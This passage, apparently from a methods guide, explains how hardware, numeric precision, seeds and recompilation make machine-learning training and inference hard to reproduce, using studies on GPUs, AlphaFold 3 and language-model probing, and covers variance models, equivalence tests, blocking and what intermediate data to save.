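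In these experiments, a one-bit change affects individual predictions much more than overall accuracy. Two of the one-bit models typically differ in accuracy by about 0.3 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test images, but they give different answers on about 1,060 images (10.6%). Two models with 90% accuracy and completely independent errors would disagree on at least 18% of images, so the observed rate is more than half of that minimum. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, a bigger network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points after one-bit changes, but pairs of models disagreed on 20.6% of images.

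In one pair of runs, the accuracies of the original and the one-bit version differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first of 500 passes through the data, and by 10.42 points after the third (30.85% and 41.27%). They finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. A log of accuracy after each pass would show the early divergence, whereas the final accuracies alone would suggest that the rerun had nearly succeeded.

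Summers and Dinneen found much the same in a small language model, where pairs of models disagreed on 17.7% of predictions after a one-bit change and on 17.4% when all the usual sources of randomness varied. The one-bit change did not alter any test predictions in linear models, because their loss has a single minimum. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

Changing the number format has a similar effect within a few steps. Jadhav trained Moto's motion vocabulary for 200 steps in BF16 and again in FP32, with the same initial weights and batches. The losses were 0.145 and 0.147, but the two versions assigned the same code only 46% of the time.

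### Why the timing of a perturbation matters

More recent experiments look at when in training a small change has the most effect. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made training fully deterministic and then introduced a single disturbance:

1. They trained a network up to step $t$ and made two copies.
2. They added a small amount of noise to the weights of one copy.
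3. They trained both copies to the end with identical batches and random numbers.
4. They measured how far apart the two finished networks were.

One of their measures is the loss barrier. They take weighted averages of the two sets of weights and compare the loss of each average network with the corresponding average of the two losses:

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha w + (1-\alpha)w'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(w) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(w')\Big].$$

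If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.5, the barrier $B$ is at least 1.4, and the two networks lie in different valleys. If $B$ is close to zero, they probably lie in the same valley.

Changing a single weight in an image classifier at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, noise had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. Using a wider, shallower network and increasing the learning rate more slowly each made the early phase more stable, but the two together did not remove the instability.

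These results seem to conflict with those of Summers and Dinneen, who delayed the randomness instead. Even when their runs were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as they did without the delay. Two differences between the experiments probably explain the apparent conflict. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training. The experiments also used different measures, and Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks in the same valley can still give different answers on individual examples.

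A run that switches to another GPU partway through is closer to Summers and Dinneen's design, because the rounding differs at every later step. If the switch comes late, the model may well end up in the same valley as it would have without the switch, but some of its predictions will probably still change.

Starting from a trained model usually helps, but longer pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on school mathematics problems.

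The distance between two sets of weights is a poor substitute for these comparisons. It correlated with the barrier in the image models, but there was little or no correlation in the fine-tuned language models. If the curvature in the formula for $\Delta$ stayed constant and negative, the distance would grow exponentially during training, but it did not. The formula is better at describing how neighbouring runs begin to separate than at predicting where they end up.

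### Training on a different chip

A training run can be repeated exactly on a single type of GPU. In *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks* (2021), 12 training runs with the same initial weights on the same GPU gave identical losses after the researchers turned off cuDNN. *mlf-core* (2021), which describes a framework for deterministic training, reports the same loss on two machines with identical hardware. A third machine with different hardware gave a different result, even with every deterministic setting on.

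Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, also found that models trained on three NVIDIA GPU types differed despite the same seed, software and deterministic settings. They note that such models can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. Existing patches force one order of addition (e.g. Zhuang et al., 2021, cited in Srivastava et al., 2024), but they slow training considerably and address only one GPU architecture.

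Their own method lets a second party repeat a run exactly on another type of GPU. Both parties compute in 64-bit precision (FP64) and round to FP32 after each operation. This removes most differences, but some remain when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 0.12499 and the other 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13. The first party therefore records that it rounded down, and the second party rounds down too.

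The method records rounding decisions only for values far enough from the rounded result, because copying every decision would cause new errors. If one GPU gets 0.12001 and another gets 0.11999, both should round to 0.12, but the first rounds down and the second rounds up, so copying the first GPU's decision would round the second value incorrectly. With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly repeated the training of an image model with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, with 117 million, across the three GPU types. The first party has to keep the record during the original run, so the method doesn't work for a run that finished without one.

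One run in Jadhav's study was not prepared in this way. The run, one of two versions trained without brain recordings, started on an A100, moved to an A10 and later moved back. Resuming was bit-exact on the same chip architecture but not between these two, so the arithmetic changed at two points in the run. The seed determines the initial weights and the batches, but not when the run changed machines. Reproducing the weights would require both types of GPU and the exact steps at which the moves happened, which Jadhav's paper does not give.

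Two other runs are even harder to repeat. For about two days, each accidentally ran as two processes started from the same checkpoint. Jadhav notes that every saved state is a valid continuation, but a colleague cannot tell from the seed which process produced it. Regenerating even an ordinary run without brain recordings would take about 330 hours on an A100. The saved checkpoints are the only way to examine these two runs' models again.

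The moves also complicate Jadhav's comparison of two training seeds, because the versions differed in hardware history and training length as well as seed. If Summers and Dinneen's findings apply to this program, any one of these differences could have produced much of the disagreement, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the seed.

A resumption test needs a strict criterion to detect such problems. For a later training stage, Jadhav stopped a run after 200 of 400 small batches, resumed it and compared it with an uninterrupted run. The losses differed by at most 0.08%, a difference small enough for many purposes but thousands of times larger than a single FP32 rounding step. The test alone cannot show whether rounding errors had grown or the program had failed to restore something.

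### Studying someone else's training run

Most researchers avoid these problems by using checkpoints that others have released. Pythia is a suite of language models of different sizes, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, with checkpoints from throughout training. The OLMo family also includes intermediate checkpoints. A colleague can download the same files the researcher used and analyse a small model's development on a laptop.

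However, even hundreds of checkpoints from one run record only one training history. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all runs with a given recipe would show a sudden transition. The probability that $n$ independent runs all show it is $q^n$. A single run therefore has a 5% chance of showing a transition that occurs in only 5% of runs. If nine runs all show it, values of $q$ below about 0.72 are hard to reconcile with the result, because they would produce it less than 5% of the time. One run also gives no information about how much the transition's timing varies between runs.

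Suites with several seeds make such comparisons possible. PolyPythias adds nine seeds for several of the smaller Pythia models, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used them to study attention heads that look at the previous token. For models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, Trott gave every seed the same stories at 16 checkpoints and calculated, for each head,

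$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to the one before it.

In all four model sizes, the highest value of $R_h$ began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across seeds and sizes. The positions of the heads varied more, so a researcher who had studied only one seed could have generalized correctly about when these heads appear but wrongly about where they appear.

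Pythia's early checkpoints come at roughly doubling intervals, so seeds whose transitions happened a few hundred steps apart could look the same. Looking at the previous token is also one of the simplest and most useful things a head can do, as Trott acknowledges, so more complex mechanisms may vary more. For example, the set of important heads was different in each of Xu's six training runs of one small model.

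Restarting training from a released checkpoint would be cheaper than training from the beginning, but it would probably understate this variation. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances matter most early in training, and all the restarted runs would share that phase.

### Variation between probes and between training runs

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, June 2026) shows how easily two kinds of variation can be confused. The study uses 37 checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps of one OLMo-2 training run. At each checkpoint, it tests whether linear probes can distinguish between paired sentences that differ in a word or two. The whole analysis took about six hours on a MacBook.

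Reblitz-Richardson says a distinction has emerged at the first checkpoint where the probes' accuracy, averaged over 16 layers, reaches 70%. Probes could separate sentences with a morally loaded word, such as "betrayed", from sentences with a neutral one, such as "greeted", by step 1,000. They could separate positive from negative adjectives at step 2,000 and detect grammatical errors at step 6,000.

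A harder test used pairs in which the moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson repeated this test with four seeds, which gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. It is uncertain whether this ability appears before or after grammar. The average of the four accuracy curves crossed 70% at step 5,000, before the onset of grammar, but two of the seeds had onsets after it, and the grammar test used only one seed.

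The four onsets vary because the seed decides which sentence pairs go into the test set and, in three of the four cases, also sets the probe's initial weights. The main runs did not seed the initial weights. This can affect the result because the probes train for only 50 passes with no penalty on the weights, so they may stop before they reach a unique best solution. Reblitz-Richardson therefore expects reruns of the main results to match within seed variation, not bit for bit.

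When accuracy rises slowly near the threshold, a small change in accuracy can move the onset by many steps. If accuracy rises by one percentage point per 1,000 steps, an error of 2.5 points, the standard deviation across seeds at step 5,000, moves the onset by 2,500 steps.

None of this variation comes from training the language model, because every probe examined the same 37 checkpoints. Let $O_{rs}$ be the onset in training run $r$ with probe seed $s$, and $\bar O_r$ its average over probe seeds. The total variance has two parts:

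$$\mathrm{Var}(O_{rs}) = \mathrm{Var}_r(\bar O_r) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(O_{rs})\big].$$

The first part is the variance between training runs, and the second is the average variance between probes within a run. The four onsets have a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which gives a rough estimate of the second part for this run but no estimate of the first. Fitting 100 more probes would make the estimate of this run's onset more precise, but the onset in another run might still be thousands of steps earlier or later.

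A researcher could estimate how much probe accuracy varies between training runs and between probe fits by fitting five probes at each checkpoint of the nine PolyPythias seeds. That would produce 45 accuracy curves for one model size without training any new language models.

More seeds cannot correct a flaw in the measurement. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much noise it took to push the probes' accuracy below 60%. On the context-dependent pairs, this level fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, averaged over the four seeds, and the drop passed a decision rule fixed in advance. But the same amount of noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the typical size of each layer's activations, the decline disappeared.

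## Whether conclusions survive when the outputs differ

A rerun on another machine can change most of a model's outputs and still support the original conclusion. Whether it does is hard to judge fairly afterwards, because someone who has seen both sets of results can usually find an interpretation under which they agree. In two studies from late 2026, researchers limited that freedom by preregistering their hypotheses and decision rules, which means they recorded them before collecting the main data.

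### Nine verdicts on two GPUs

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied harnesses, which are the prompts, token limits, retry rules and answer parsers around a model whose weights stay fixed. One of their models, Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity, has 1.7 billion weights and extra training on the biology of ageing. They ran it first on an RTX 5090 and then, in October 2026, on an RTX PRO 6000, which has the same chip architecture.

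Both runs used the same software, requests and questions, a temperature of zero, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Even so, the tokens differed in 58.2% of calls on the replication set of questions and 57.6% on the test set. In extra runs that sampled with a seed for each request, about 67% of calls differed.

The batch-invariant mode does not guarantee the same results on different GPUs, so it had not failed. During the second round, Xu and Chen's rental account ran out of money and they lost their machine. They continued on another RTX PRO 6000 and, as a check, repeated 900 calls for each of three models, and every token matched.

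Xu and Chen had fixed three hypotheses about "thinking", the reasoning that the model writes before its answer:

- Turning thinking off is more accurate than limiting thinking and answer to 512 tokens together, mostly because the limit leaves some answers unreadable.
- Turning thinking off is at most 5 percentage points less accurate than a "rescue", which retries without thinking whenever the first attempt reaches the limit.
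- Forcing thinking to end after 512 tokens, with up to 1,500 more for the answer, reduces both cut-off texts and unreadable answers by more than 5 points.

Each hypothesis was tested on questions about ageing, on MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) and on GSM8K. Each verdict depends on where a bootstrap interval lies relative to a threshold. The table gives the nine verdicts from the first GPU.

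| Hypothesis | Ageing | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain comes from readable answers | No gain to explain | No gain to explain | No gain to explain |
| At most 5 points worse than the rescue | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Fewer cut-off and unreadable answers | No room to improve | Inconclusive | No room to improve |

All nine verdicts were the same on the second GPU, in both the replication and the test set. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in every setting. Of the 54 intervals for these changes, 2 excluded zero, about as many as chance would produce if the GPU had no effect.

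Some of these verdicts would have been hard to overturn. On the ageing questions and GSM8K, the model almost never reached the 512-token limit, so forcing it to stop earlier could not have helped on either GPU. The inconclusive verdict could have changed more easily. The forced ending reduced cut-off texts by 6.0 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 8.5, so an upward shift of just over 1.2 points would have put the whole interval above 5. But the recorded reason for stopping differed between the GPUs in only 72 of 36,080 test calls.

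The comparison covers one model, two GPUs of one architecture and 9 of the model's 19 main endpoints. Xu and Chen call it descriptive. They did not rerun four endpoints that depend on an automated search for better prompts, or six that test whether replication would reveal known defects. A search may be more sensitive to hardware, because one changed answer can alter which prompt it keeps. Liu and Chen's rerun, in which a detector's AUROC fell by 0.21, involved searches.

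In Xu and Chen's data, too, accuracy stayed nearly constant while individual answers changed. They ran the untuned Qwen3-1.7B on the same 799 MMLU-Pro test questions in two rounds of the project, first on an RTX PRO 6000 and later on an RTX 5090. The model's answer differed on about 20% of the questions, and 62 questions (7.8% of the total) changed between right and wrong. About 34 answers became right and 28 became wrong, so accuracy only rose from 38.4% to 39.2%. Xu and Chen suspect the change of GPU caused the differences but did not test this. SmolLM3-3B, which ran on the same type of GPU in both rounds, gave the same answer to every question both times.

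### Platform, recompilation and seed in AlphaFold 3

Pazienza's AlphaFold 3 study, completed in November 2026, compares the effect of changing the platform with the effects of changing the seed and of recompiling the same program for the same chip. Recompiling can change the arithmetic on a GPU because the compiler may pick different kernels.

Pazienza therefore ran every prediction twice on each TPU and on the L4, each time in a new process that compiled the model from scratch. The table shows how often each change affected the result. A structure counts as correct if the small molecule lies within 0.2 nanometres of its experimentally measured position and passes a set of physical plausibility checks.

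| What changed | Different top-ranked structure | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recompilation on either TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Recompilation on the L4 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| TPU v6e to L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| New seed on the TPU v6e | Not meaningful | 9.7% |

The first column has no value for a new seed because each seed produces its own five candidates, which don't correspond to those from another seed. Changing the seed affected correctness almost three times as much as changing the platform.

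Recompilation never changed a result on the TPUs, so the whole 18.0% comes from the change of chip and the code compiled for it. On the L4, part of the apparent platform effect would have occurred without changing platforms. Subtracting that part (7.3%) leaves an excess of 13.3 points between the TPU v6e and the L4, with an interval from 8.7 to 18.0. For correctness, the excess was 1.7 points, and the interval included zero.

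The top-ranked structure changed in 12.0% of predictions between the L4 and the A100. Recompilation on the A100 alone changed it in 10.0%. Someone who had run the predictions only once on each GPU would have attributed the full 12.0% to the hardware.

### Near-ties and a remedy

AlphaFold 3 often gives its two best candidates almost the same score. The median gap was 0.0012, while changing platform typically moved a score by 0.0003 (between the TPUs) or 0.0006 (between the TPU v6e and the L4). Switching TPUs changed the top-ranked structure for 38.3% of predictions in the fifth with the smallest gaps and 6.7% in the fifth with the largest.

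Pazienza's simple model of this effect assumes that the gap follows an exponential distribution and that a new platform adds independent normal noise to each score. If $r$ is the median shift in score divided by the median gap, the top two candidates swap places with probability

$$P = \tfrac12 - e^{a^2/2}\,\Phi(-a), \qquad a \approx 1.45\,r,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the TPU v6e and the L4, $r$ is about 0.54, which gives 21%, close to the observed 20.7%. For the two TPUs it is about 0.27, which gives 12%, well below the observed 18.0%. The model omits swaps with the third, fourth and fifth candidates, which may explain some of the shortfall.

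This analysis was exploratory, but a later experiment supports it. Pazienza added random noise to the output of the trunk, the part of the network that processes the input before AlphaFold 3 samples any structures. Even noise 64 times smaller than BF16's largest relative rounding error changed some choices.

Most of the changes in correctness were borderline too. Across nine comparisons, 39 predictions changed in both their top-ranked structure and its correctness. In 33 of them, both versions placed the molecule within 0.2 nanometres of the right position and differed only in whether it passed the check on its minimum distance from the protein.

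The accelerators agreed on nearly all top-ranked structures when the trunk ran in FP32 and matrix multiplication was set to its highest precision. The TPU v6e and the L4 disagreed on 0.3% of these structures, and no pair among the five accelerators (two TPUs and three GPUs) disagreed on more than 2.0%. With only one of the two changes, the TPU v6e and the L4 still disagreed on at least 20% of predictions. Using both took about 50% longer, and the coordinates still weren't identical.

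Higher precision did not make AlphaFold 3 more accurate. The success rate per seed was 70.7% on all five accelerators, compared with 70.0% to 71.0% at lower precision. But higher precision changed which structure ranked first in 16% to 25% of predictions, so switching to it partway through a project adds a new difference between earlier and later results.

At the default precision, benchmark scores differed by up to 6.7 points between platforms. The 6.7-point gap was measured using the best-scoring structure from all five seeds for each of 60 targets, and it represents four targets that were correct on the L4 and wrong on the TPU v6e. Pazienza's interval for the gap runs from 1.7 to 13.3 points, but four changes would all favor the same platform by chance one time in eight, and this was the largest gap in six comparisons. Recompiling alone moved the L4's score by 5.0 points. The gap is therefore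 stronger evidence that scores on a 60-target benchmark are unstable than that the L4 predicts structures better.

The TPU v5e and the L4 returned different structures 26.4% of the time with one seed and 48.3% of the time with twenty, probably because a larger pool of candidates contains more near-ties. The two platforms' success rates still stayed within 1.7 points of each other.

### A variance model for two machines

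The same sources of variation affect a study of sampled text. Let $y_{ijk}$ be 1 if sample $k$ for prompt $j$ on platform $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall success rate, $a_i$ is the effect of the platform, and $b_j$ reflects how easy the prompt is. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is the extra effect of a platform on a particular prompt, and $e_{ijk}$ is the randomness of sampling. If two platforms each produce $k$ independent samples for the same $n$ prompts, the difference between their success rates has variance

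$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_1-\bar y_2)=\frac{2\sigma_c^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{nk}.$$

Prompt difficulty cancels out because both platforms use the same prompts. More samples per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both terms.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 prompts with 10 samples each on an A100 and again on an H100, and every prompt has a success rate of 0.5. Sampling then has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. With no interaction, the standard error of the difference is

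$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Two machines with exactly the same success rate would differ by more than 3.1 points in one comparison out of twenty.

Sampling variance is highest when every prompt has a success rate of 0.5. If half the prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the average is still 0.5, but the variance falls to 0.09 and the standard error to 0.9 points.

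A researcher can see some of these terms by subtracting the old score from the new one for each item. The average difference estimates the platform effect, and the spread of the differences reflects interaction and sampling. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) divides deviations into bias and noise in this way. Its author used language models to rate emotions in videos, recomputed the ratings in 2026 after an update to the GPU setup, and reports that they were highly reproducible.

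### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

If scores on the A100 and H100 differ by 1 point with a standard error of 1.6, the difference is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, so the H100's true score could still be 3 points higher. Small studies often find no significant difference because they are too small to detect one.

To show equivalence, the researcher first chooses a margin, such as 2 points. She then tests whether she can rule out a difference below −2 and, separately, one above 2. At the usual 5% level for each test, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2. With 2,000 samples per machine, the 90% interval extends 2.6 points on either side of the estimate, so she could not show equivalence even if the two measured success rates were identical.

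For an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference, the number of samples per machine is

$$N = 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.645+1.282}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 1.282 comes from a 10% chance of missing the margin on each side. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.02$, $N$ is about 10,700, or 54 samples for each of the 200 prompts.

This calculation makes the favourable assumptions that the true difference is zero and that there is no interaction between platform and prompt. If the true difference were 1 point, which is still inside the margin, the researcher would need about 31,000 samples per machine. If platform-specific effects on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 5 points ($\sigma_c = 0.05$), 54 samples per prompt would give her only a 53% chance of showing equivalence. At 7 points, she could not raise that chance to 80% by taking more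 samples from the same 200 prompts, and would have to add prompts. Interaction has this effect only if she wants to generalize beyond the 200 prompts she chose.

At temperature zero, the two machines often give the same answer, which makes comparisons more precise. If correctness differs on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. For Xu and Chen's untuned Qwen3-1.7B, $d$ was 0.078 and $n$ was 799, so the standard error is at most about 1.0 point. The 90% interval for the difference between the two rounds runs from −0.9 to 2.4 points, which is narrow enough to show equivalence within 3 points but narrowly misses 2. An 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points would require about 1,700 questions.

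Xu and Chen used the same formula to plan a test of whether one setting was at most 5 points less accurate than another on 527 GSM8K problems. The two settings could differ in correctness on up to 32.5% of the problems. Even if they were equally accurate overall, the test had only a 19% chance of showing that the first was within the 5-point margin after correction for multiple comparisons. Knowing this beforehand makes it harder to mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of a difference.

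Pazienza also set a margin of 2 percentage points for differences in AlphaFold 3's success rate between platforms, but 60 targets were too few to test it. Each target is worth 1.67 points, and a typical interval spanned about 10 points. The interval for the difference between the TPU v5e and the L4 fell within the margin with two seeds, but not with any larger number up to twenty. Pazienza concludes that the study could not answer the question as designed.

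Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether pricing programs in simulated markets earn more when they keep meeting the same competitor than when competitors rotate. They measured profit on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (monopoly) and set 0.10 as the smallest effect worth detecting. They expected no effect in markets with only two programs, because rotation cannot change who meets whom. Five blocks of runs gave an estimated effect of −0.032, with an interval from −0.190 to 0.130. Another 25 blocks gave −0.025, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.015. Neither result is significant, but the interval from the larger set is narrow enough to rule out an effect of 0.10 in either direction.

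### Hardware as a blocking factor

The researcher may also want to compare two conditions, such as two prompts, rather than two machines. Suppose she samples condition A on an A100 in March and condition B on an H100 in June. If the true effect of the condition is $\tau$, the expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar y_B-\bar y_A]=\tau+(a_{\text{H100}}-a_{\text{A100}}).$$

More samples make the estimate of this sum more precise but cannot separate its two parts. Li and Li's comparison of theorem-proving conditions on four GPUs and on two GPUs has the same weakness.

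Blocking solves the problem. A block is a group of runs that share some source of variation, such as a machine, and include every condition. The researcher runs both conditions on each machine, here an A100 and an H100, subtracts one condition's result from the other's within each machine, and averages the two differences. The subtraction removes any shift that a machine adds equally to both conditions. If the two differences are further apart than sampling can explain, the effect itself may depend on the hardware.

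In their main experiment, Arslan and colleagues ran all eight conditions once in each of five blocks, for 40 runs in total. Runs in the same block started from identical parameters. They randomly assigned the conditions eight further seeds, which controlled sampling and the pairing of competitors. Keeping the same competitor raised average profit by 0.27 (interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs.

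Their measure of whether programs learn to punish a competitor's price cut was much less stable. They report that it can change sign between two machines, but one of the seeds also differed between those runs, so either the machine or the seed could be responsible. Running both values of that seed on both machines would separate the two effects.

A researcher who rents GPUs can put all the conditions for one batch of prompts into a single job, in random order, so that they run on the same machine. If the provider replaces the machine between jobs, the new machine counts as a new block. If the provider replaces it during a job, she should rerun the whole block.

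Where a full second block costs too much, repeating one condition on the second machine gives a rough idea of the platform's effect. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) does this when comparing a new training program with an established one, llm.c, on GPT-2. After 2,000 steps, the two programs' losses differed by 0.0608, while two llm.c runs on different machines differed by only 0.0035. The number of GPUs and the batch size also changed between the llm.c runs, so 0.0035 reflects all three changes. One repeat is a poor estimate of normal variation, but a gap 17 times as large is unlikely to come from the machine alone.

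### Seeds, prompts and models

Standard errors also depend on what counts as an independent observation. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compares two language models with 500 million weights each, one trained on a Cerebras system and the other on an NVIDIA A100. Their scores on eight benchmarks differed by less than 0.5% in relative terms. The paper concludes that the hardware did not affect performance, but it gives no uncertainty intervals for the differences.

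The A100 model scored slightly higher on all eight benchmarks. The benchmarks all test the same two models, one from a single training run on each machine, so any accidental advantage of one model can appear in all eight results. This makes the agreement less surprising than it would be if the benchmarks were independent, in which case eight differences would all favour the same machine by chance less than 1% of the time. Measuring how much the hardware matters would require several training runs on each machine.

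The right unit also depends on the claim. Take the earlier example of 200 prompts with 10 samples each, half with a success rate of 90% and half with 10%. The standard error for the difference between two machines was 0.9 points. For the success rate on one machine, as an estimate for all prompts of this kind, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{200}+\frac{0.09}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points, because the variance between prompts (0.16) no longer cancels. Treating the 2,000 samples as independent would give 1.1 points. Taking 100 samples per prompt instead of 10 would only reduce the true figure to 2.8.

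Even separate questions may not be independent. In their later experiments, Xu and Chen use CREAK, a set of true and false claims, many of which share a subject, so they resample whole groups of related claims. By their estimate, grouping could increase the variance by a factor of up to 27.5, in which case the 6,799 test claims would carry only as much information as about 250 independent ones.

Those experiments also repeat an automated prompt search five times per condition, which adds a second unit of replication. The variance of the difference between conditions A and B is

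$$V=\frac{s_A^2}{5}+\frac{s_B^2}{5}+V_{\text{rows}},$$

where $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances between searches and $V_{\text{rows}}$ comes from the choice of test questions. Adding test questions reduces only the last term. Every search in a condition used the same 300 questions, so the interval does not show how much the result would change with a different 300.

Claims about models in general need to be tested on many models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction found in one model's activations, such as one that makes the model refuse requests, also works in another model. The study used a linear map to translate between the two models' activations. With 11 models there are 110 ordered pairs, but each model belongs to 20 of them, so one unusual model can affect many results.

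Armstrong and colleagues resampled models instead of pairs, which made their intervals two to three times wider. In one test, the translated direction had on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction, with an interval from 37% to 70%. An interval half as wide, from about 46% to 62%, would have made the result look much more certain.

They also repeated the main experiments with five seeds. Each seed redrew the prompts that defined the direction, the data for fitting the map and the random control directions, but the evaluation prompts stayed the same. Agreement between the seeds therefore shows that the result does not depend on one lucky draw of training data, but no number of seeds run this way would show that it holds for other evaluation prompts.

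## Saving intermediate data so that the analysis can be rerun without a GPU

If the researcher publishes one row per test rollout, listing the problem and whether the probe was right, a reader who doubts the interval around her 71% can recompute it on a laptop. With only the 71%, the reader has to rent a GPU and sample new text, which probably won't match the researcher's.

Sandve, Nekrutenko and colleagues (2013), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Computational Research*, advise keeping every intermediate file there is room for. They wrote for biologists, but their reasons also apply to AI model analyses. Browsing intermediate files can reveal a bug that isn't apparent from the final numbers, and when a rerun disagrees with the original, the files show the step where the results first differ. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* gives similar advice about simulated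 data and parameter estimates.

Another of the ten rules is to record the seed of every random step. Sandve and colleagues write that the same seed gives identical results every time. That holds for the researcher's bootstrap on a laptop with fixed software, but not for text sampled on a different GPU. Some programs also make the rule hard to follow. *Reproducible big data science*, which applies the ten rules to a genomics workflow, reports that one tool in the workflow neither sets nor records a seed. Such a tool's output is the only record of its random draws.

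### What each file lets a stranger do

Suppose each of the researcher's 10,000 rollouts is 500 tokens long. Her model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and each number takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format. Saving every activation would require

$$10{,}000 \times 500 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ TB}.$$

Her probe uses one vector per rollout. Together these vectors take 82 MB, or 1/16,000 of the size of the full activations. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a reader could download the vectors in about 7 seconds, while the full activations would take 29 hours. Token IDs usually need 4 bytes each, because 2 bytes can number only 65,536 tokens and many vocabularies are larger, so the IDs for all 5 million tokens take 20 MB.

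| Saved file | Approximate size | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers plotted in the figure | Under 1 KB | Redraw the figure |
| One row per rollout (problem, grade, probe score) | 200 KB | Recompute intervals and try other statistics |
| Token IDs | 20 MB | Regrade answers and, with a GPU, recompute activations |
| One activation per rollout | 82 MB | Refit the probe or try another kind |
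| All activations at layer 16 | 41 GB | Probe other positions in the text |
| All activations | 1.3 TB | Probe any layer and position |
| Checkpoint of the model | 14 GB | With a GPU, sample new text and run new experiments |

Redrawing a figure from its plotted values catches little beyond plotting mistakes. Sandve and colleagues suggest also saving the data behind the plot. For a histogram, that means keeping the unbinned values so that a reader can choose different bins.

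A reader can answer many more questions with the rows for individual rollouts, relative to their size. Each row needs the problem's identifier so that a reader can resample whole problems, as the researcher did. She should also save the probe's score, not only its classification, because a reader can then compute an AUROC or change the threshold.

Readers can use the saved tokens to find mistakes that don't show in the rows. Suppose the grading program marked "1,250" as wrong because the answer key had "1250". A reader could find this error in the tokens and correct the grades. The probe was trained on the faulty grades, so the reader would also need the 82 MB of activations to refit it. With both, the reader could correct the whole analysis without a GPU.

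The researcher can also publish the tokens in place of most of the 1.3 TB, since anyone with a GPU can run them through the model again to recompute any activation. If she names the exact checkpoint, she can publish only the tokens and the vectors her claims depend on, and anyone who wants the other layers can pay to recompute them.

The model's next-token scores take too much space to save in full, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens they would need 1.5 TB. The 20 highest scores at each position, saved with their token IDs, take about 600 MB and are enough to show where two tokens were nearly tied.

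*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) tests ways of shrinking the memory a language model keeps of earlier tokens. In a rerun of 48 prompts on two rented RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, 32 texts matched those from an earlier run on a different chip. Because the study had not saved the raw scores and the other 16 texts had diverged, it could not compare the two devices' predictions on the same text.

Saving the activations in FP32 is the safe choice. If the model ran in BF16, a BF16 copy loses nothing, but NumPy, the usual Python library for such arrays, has no BF16 type of its own. Converting to FP16 can turn a large activation into infinity, because FP16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504. For one vector per rollout, using FP32 adds only 82 MB.

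On a rented machine, a program should save results to permanent storage as it produces them. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), the program appended the result of every distinct forward pass to a file, so the several runs that driver faults interrupted could resume where they had stopped. One script rebuilds every number and figure from the saved files.

### Keeping records that can answer a later question

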